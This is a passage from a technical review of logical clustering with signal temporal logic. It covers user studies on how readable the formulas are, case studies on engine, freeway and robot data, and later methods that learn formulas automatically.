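Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues base their case for readability on the formula's length and do not test it on readers. Such tests are often missing in the field. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic formulas were interpretable. Three cited supporting research from the social sciences, and none tested the claim on people other than the authors. Their examples of such claims include a 2020 paper on classifying time series by Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh, Vazquez-Chanlatte and others.

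Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 62 people, mostly from the general public but with some formal-methods experts. Participants saw the starting position of a simple capture-the-flag game and an STL specification for one team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, at least one could lose, or no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases.

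Participants' average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give about 33%. Participants tended to accept specifications, so they usually judged the valid ones correctly but missed those that allowed a loss. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

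The specifications in the experiment had between 17 and 49 symbols, and neither their length nor their depth of nesting significantly predicted accuracy, although there was a slight trend towards more errors on complex ones. The lane-change formula is of similar length. A bound on the length of a cluster formula is therefore weak evidence that people will understand it. The experiment presented some specifications as indented English text and others as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but it did not make them significantly more accurate.

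*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up experiment that tested whether practice helps. Each of 55 people judged ten specifications, this time choosing only between valid and invalid. One group just answered. The other two groups first had to draw three winning paths before calling a specification valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. For one of these two groups, software checked whether the paths met the specification.

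Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The group that only answered scored 62%, the group that drew paths 66%, and the group that also received feedback 67%. These differences were not significant, though every group did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was higher than in 2023, but this does not show that people read better, since guessing between two answers is easier than among three. The specifications were also longer, at 43 to 97 symbols.

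Previously untrained people did much better in a study reported in *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025). The system in that study finds video clips of a simulated car that match a query such as "starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4". The user builds the query from drop-down menus, and the system translates it into a temporal-logic formula. After about ten minutes of training, 40 people answered six multiple-choice questions that involved matching queries with clips or English descriptions. About 90% answered correctly on four of the questions, and on all six they did significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing.

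The study suggests that laypeople can use temporal logic when an interface limits them to a few patterns and names the conditions in familiar words. It does not show that they can read logical notation, because the participants never saw the formulas. About 90% of the wrong answers came from participants mixing up "behind" and "in front of" or ignoring conditions on what happens between the start and end of a clip.

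Reading a cluster's formula is closer to this matching task than to validation. In the capture-the-flag experiments, a participant had to imagine every plan that the specification allowed and look for one that loses. An engineer reading a cluster's formula mainly needs to know what the traces have in common, and can look at plots of them at the same time. Earlier research also suggests that this kind of reading is easier. Siu and colleagues describe a study by Greenman and others of linear temporal logic (LTL), a related language for true-or-false signals. The participants, who all had some training, tended to do well at translating formulas into English and made more mistakes translating English into formulas.

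But a cluster formula repeats one template with different numbers and negates most of the copies, so the reader has to compare the copies to see what the formula allows. An engineer who uses the formula to monitor new recordings also has to consider everything it might accept, including traces like Q. That is much closer to the task on which people did poorly. None of these studies tested formulas produced by logical clustering.

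In a more recent approach, people judge examples instead of formulas. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool that uses a language model to turn an English description into several candidate formulas. The tool then finds concrete cases where the candidates give different results and asks the user to accept or reject each one. It eliminates a candidate after two votes against it. In their experiments, the tool made users significantly more accurate with text-matching patterns and access-control rules. With LTL, it allowed novices to do as well as people with training.

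The tool does not handle real-valued signals, but the same idea would suit logical clustering, where the user already has a collection of traces. A program could search the collection for traces that satisfy one candidate formula but not another. P, for instance, satisfies the L-shaped formula but not the box formula. An engineer who looks at a plot of P and decides that P belongs in the cluster has ruled out the box formula without reading it.

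## Choosing the template, and what the case studies found

Logical clustering can find only differences that the user's template can express. The overshoot template sorts cars by how far and how soon they stray from their path, and no choice of numbers will make it pick out drivers who brake too hard. A user who doesn't know what to look for may therefore not get far. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues raise this objection themselves and argue that the template is no burden, for three reasons:

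- Engineers can draw on existing pools of templates, either by hand or with a program that tries one after another.
- Even when a designer already knows the right template, the method still automates the labelling of the traces, and the resulting formulas can label new data.
- Other ways of clustering time series also start from a choice of features, and that choice takes knowledge of the domain too.

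They tried the method on a diesel engine, freeway traffic and student robots. The three arguments hold up better in some of these studies than in others.

### A diesel engine

The engine study concerned an early prototype of a controller that decides how much exhaust gas to recirculate. The controller computes a reference value and adjusts the engine to follow it. Engineers usually check such a controller by eye for unusual overshoots or slow reactions after the reference jumps.

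ST-Lib, a library published in 2016 by a group including Jin, Deshmukh and Seshia, has templates for detecting faults of this kind. Users still have to supply the numbers, such as how large a deviation counts as an overshoot. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used clustering to find these numbers in the data.

They had 33 recordings, which they cut into one-second windows starting every half second. This gave more than two million short traces, which at that spacing means about 280 hours of engine data. The analysis had two stages:

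1. **Find the steps.** The template is F( ẍ > m ∧ F[0,w](ẍ < −m) ), where ẍ is the signal's second derivative. It holds if ẍ rises above m and then falls below −m within w seconds, as it does when the signal jumps to a higher level. The traces formed three clusters. The authors looked at representative traces, chose one cluster as the genuine steps and took the values of m and w from its box. They call the resulting formula step*.
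2. **Find the overshoots.** The template is step* ∧ F[0,w](x − x_r > c), where x_r is the reference value. This time there were five clusters, and the authors judged two of them to be overshoots.

This method gives a vague requirement such as "no large overshoot" a numerical threshold. An engineer looks at a few traces from each cluster, decides which clusters are faulty and reads the threshold off the edge of the box instead of guessing it. Deshmukh and colleagues left the box open at the top because a larger overshoot is still an overshoot. They withhold the numbers as proprietary, so outsiders cannot judge whether the thresholds are sensible.

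Most overshoots came soon after the step, but those in one of the two overshoot clusters came later. The authors suggest that in these cases the signal either rose slowly or oscillated more and more widely before settling. Their formula for the late cluster requires the signal to exceed the threshold within a longer time but not within a shorter one, so it would reject a growing oscillation whose early swings already exceed the threshold.

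Another problem with the template as printed is that it measures w from the start of the window, not from the step. If a step comes 0.6 seconds into a window and the overshoot peaks at 0.8 seconds, the same peak comes at 0.3 seconds in the next window, which starts half a second later. One overshoot can therefore produce both a "late" point and an "early" one. If Deshmukh and colleagues ran the template in this form, the two clusters may partly reflect where the windows began. Many ST-Lib templates avoid this by placing the second condition inside the first "eventually", so that time is measured from the step. Even then, "late" would mean less than a second after the step, because both events must fit in one window.

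The study partly supports the argument about template pools. ST-Lib supplied usable templates, but the researchers picked the two they needed and set the window length "by observation and experience". They left combining their method with a systematic search to future work.

### Lane changes on a freeway

The freeway data came from eight cameras that recorded 45 minutes of traffic on a 640-metre stretch of US-101. Of 4,824 vehicles, 896 changed lane at least once. The authors wanted to identify aggressive drivers by how briefly they stay in a lane before leaving it. For each lane Lᵢ they used the template

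F( x ≠ Lᵢ ∧ F[0,ε]( x = Lᵢ U[ε,τᵢ] x ≠ Lᵢ ) ),

which holds if the car at some point enters the lane and leaves it again within about τᵢ seconds. They applied it to lanes 2, 3 and 4 and ignored lanes 1 and 5, which drivers use to enter and exit the freeway. The three times are independent of one another, so the ranking of the parameters makes no difference here.

The table lists the eight clusters. A dash means that the cars never both entered and left that lane.

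| Cars | Time in lane 2 (s) | Time in lane 3 (s) | Time in lane 4 (s) | Authors' description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 626 | – | – | – | no weaving |
| 115 | – | – | up to 78 | normal |
| 44 | up to 67 | – | – | normal |
| 32 | – | up to 70 | – | normal |
| 52 | – | 0.26 to 30 | up to 65 | slightly aggressive |
| 14 | 0.56 to 54 | up to 40 | – | slightly aggressive |
| 12 | 0.56 to 32 | 1.8 to 24 | up to 31 | aggressive |
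| 1 | 76 | – | – | no weaving (an outlier) |

Apart from the single outlier, the clusters correspond to which of the three lanes a car entered and left. A short program that listed those lanes would produce the same groups without clustering. The time spent in each lane, which was supposed to measure aggression, hardly affected the result.

Deshmukh and colleagues describe the 12 aggressive drivers as weaving between all three lanes. But the template ignores direction, so it can't distinguish a car that weaves back and forth from one that crosses steadily from lane 5 to lane 1. The researchers examined representative traces, which is a reasonable check, but they don't report how many of the 12 weave.

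The cluster of 115 cars mixed two kinds of driving. One representative car moved from lane 5 to lane 4, stayed there for about 60 seconds and then moved to lane 3. The other used lane 5 to pass a car, returned to lane 4 and soon moved to lane 3. To separate the two kinds, the researchers used a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the bulk of the points. They interpreted short stays in lane 4 as aggressive driving. They had the same difficulty with the clusters of 44 and 32 cars, which they blamed on a lack of data.

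So the labelling was only partly automatic. The program formed the groups, but people named them, merged eight clusters into four types of driving and added another classifier when one cluster turned out to be mixed.

### Student robot controllers

The third study used programs that students in an online course wrote to drive a simulated robot up an incline and around obstacles. CPSGrader, which Garvit Juniwal, Seshia and others presented in 2014, already graded these programs. It grouped the robots' traces by dynamic time warping, an instructor labeled a few traces from each group, and CPSGrader fitted a template to the labels. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues wanted to do without the labels. They used two of CPSGrader's tests, which they call a "somewhat arbitrary subset" that needed no further preprocessing.

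Both templates describe a failure:

- G[0,τ](y < y_min) holds if the robot does not get past the obstacle within τ seconds.
- G[0,τ](y < y_min ∨ x > x_max), where ∨ means "or", holds if the robot at every moment is either still short of the obstacle or too far to one side. Such a robot never resumes its course.

The first template separated the robots that failed to pass the obstacle from those that only just passed it in time and those that passed it comfortably. The second produced four clusters. In one, the robots never passed the obstacle, and in two others they passed it but did not turn back to their original 45-degree heading.

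According to the authors, the earlier work had not distinguished these failures. The distinction is useful in teaching because a student whose robot gets stuck needs different advice from one whose robot doesn't turn back. It is also the paper's best answer to the objection about templates, because the instructors already had a template for this failure and clustering still showed them that students failed in several ways.

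The cluster sizes mean little, however, because students could submit as often as they liked and each attempt added a trace. A student who failed nine times before succeeding would have contributed nine failures and one success. The authors also write that their cluster of stuck robots would agree well with CPSGrader's formula, but they give no error rate.

In the three studies, the team did not measure accuracy on traces held back for testing or ask outside engineers or instructors whether the clusters help them. But they published a notebook with compressed versions of the datasets, so others could at least count how many members of each cluster satisfy its formula.

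### Searching for a template automatically

Two years later, Deshmukh and Vazquez-Chanlatte were less confident about templates, writing with three colleagues that choosing one can be hard without a good understanding of the domain, and that a very specific template may prevent the user from learning anything new. They proposed a program that searches for the template instead. Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and colleagues described it in a 2019 preprint, *Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data using Efficient Enumerative Techniques*, and published a revised version under the same title in 2020.

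The program needs traces that someone has already sorted into two classes. It then works as follows:

1. Start with the shortest templates, which are single comparisons such as x > c.
2. For each template, search along the boundary of the first class's validity domain, using Maler's algorithm. Each boundary point turns the template into a candidate formula.
3. Stop as soon as a candidate misclassifies fewer than 10% of the training traces.
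4. If no candidate does, build longer templates by adding "not", "always" or "eventually" to a shorter one, or by joining two with "and", "or", "until" or "implies".

Many of these templates are equivalent. For example, "Eventually, x always exceeds c" means the same as "it is not the case that x always eventually drops to c or below". No algorithm can detect every such pair, so the program uses an approximate test. It takes a few random traces and valuations and calculates the margin by which each trace satisfies or violates the template under each valuation. The resulting table of numbers is the template's signature, and the program skips any template whose signature matches an earlier one.

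In a test on 500 formulas, the signatures matched for every equivalent pair that used the same parameters. They also matched for some formulas that were not equivalent, so the search may occasionally skip a useful template. The time saved was modest, about 30% at best.

One of the test problems was a simple simulated system that runs either normally or under attack. With 100 training traces, the program took 39 seconds to find the formula G[0,3](x ≥ 0.9736), which made no errors in training and misclassified 2% of 100 test traces. An earlier method by Jones, Kong and Belta had a 1% error rate with a slightly longer formula. The preprint reports that the program went through only five templates, so the problem hardly required a search.

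The program took 45 minutes on a harder problem, telling normal ship tracks from two kinds of suspicious ones. Its formula for normal tracks is a single "until" with two comparisons, and it misclassified 5% of the test traces. A rival method based on decision trees had an average error of 0.7%, but its formula combined five conditions, each with two nested temporal operators. By design, the search favours short formulas and stops at the first one with an error below the 10% limit, even if a slightly longer one would make no errors.

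The preprint also includes a study of human activity that the 2020 version leaves out. The data came from phones worn at the waist, and the task was to tell people who were moving from people who were standing, sitting or lying. With 25 training traces, the program took 22 seconds to find a formula that made no errors on 10 test traces. The authors call this a significant improvement on existing methods, which were about 96% accurate. But a method that is right 96% of the time would classify all 10 traces correctly about two times in three. The preprint also counts as errors only the traces that the formula wrongly accepts, so wrongly rejected ones would not show up. Nobody wrote a template, but the program still relied on the authors' knowledge of the domain, because they chose the signal it searched, and a single threshold on that signal already separated the two classes.

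The search doesn't replace logical clustering, because it needs the labels that clustering is meant to provide. An engineer with unsorted recordings would have to sort them first, since the search can only explain an existing sorting.

### Data from many places

In their 2021 work on spatially distributed systems, Mohammadinejad and colleagues returned to unlabelled data and user-written templates. They used a logic that extends STL with distance operators such as "somewhere within d metres". Each location has its own trace and its own point in the parameter space, so the clusters are groups of locations.

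The main technical change is that a decision tree now divides the parameter space into boxes that do not overlap, whereas the 2017 paper left the designer to deal with overlaps. The tree can produce too many boxes. For Covid-19 cases at 235 locations in Los Angeles County, it split three clusters into 11 boxes. Limiting the tree's depth reduced the number to three but mislabelled fewer than 10% of the locations.

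That analysis took about 14 minutes. A study of 61 bike-sharing stations in Edinburgh took 11 minutes and found a group of stations with long waits and no bikes or free slots nearby. These stations turned out to be remote. For 107 air-quality sites in California, the program found eight clusters in just over two minutes.

The formulas still need careful reading. A place satisfies the one for Covid-19 hot spots if there are more than 3,180 new cases within 4.7 km or more than 5,611 within 15 km. The authors mention only the first condition in their explanation, although the second is enough on its own.

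### Formulas without a user's template

More recent methods don't need a template from the user, but they too need labelled data. *Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) presents STELLE, a classifier that generates STL formulas at random from a grammar that limits their size. It keeps those that behave differently from the ones it already has. A neural network then learns which formulas matter for each class, and the program combines these into an explanation. Laura Nenzi, who worked on the 2021 extension, co-wrote the paper.

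On ten standard datasets, STELLE's mean accuracy was 0.64, while one established method reached 0.79. Ferfoglia and colleagues examined the explanations on three datasets, where formulas for one correctly classified recording averaged between 4 and 9 symbols. Formulas for a whole class were longer, averaging 9, 30 and 102 symbols. Ferfoglia and colleagues also report how many members of a class satisfy its formula, which the 2017 paper does not. The shares were 67%, 50% and 75% respectively, so a class formula can miss many of the class's members.

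In *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics*, Ho, Krishna and Madnani (2026) learn formulas from sequences of timed events. Suppose a good trace and a bad one have the same events in the same order, but a job finishes after 3.5 seconds in the good trace and after 12.5 seconds in the bad one. Their program picks a whole number between the two times, such as 12, and adds the statement "the job finishes within 12 seconds" to the description of each trace. Once it has added enough statements to tell every good trace from every bad one, it passes the traces to existing software that learns formulas without time limits.

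The authors prove that these statements are always sufficient if a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks, can separate the good traces from the bad. In a study of a railway-crossing controller, the learned formulas classified up to 94.48% of 10,000 new traces correctly, but they contained about 37 operators on average. With 300 or more traces of each kind, the second stage timed out unless the program first discarded redundant statements. Discarding them made the formulas longer and less accurate.

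Ho and colleagues' method does not work directly on real-valued signals. To use it on car speeds, someone would first have to define events such as "the speed exceeds 20", which means choosing thresholds themselves, whereas logical clustering finds them in the data. Users who have a template can still supply it to Ho and colleagues' program. Supplying one for a common pattern, "whenever p is false, q follows within 2 seconds", cut the running time on the longest traces from 17.5 seconds to 3.6.
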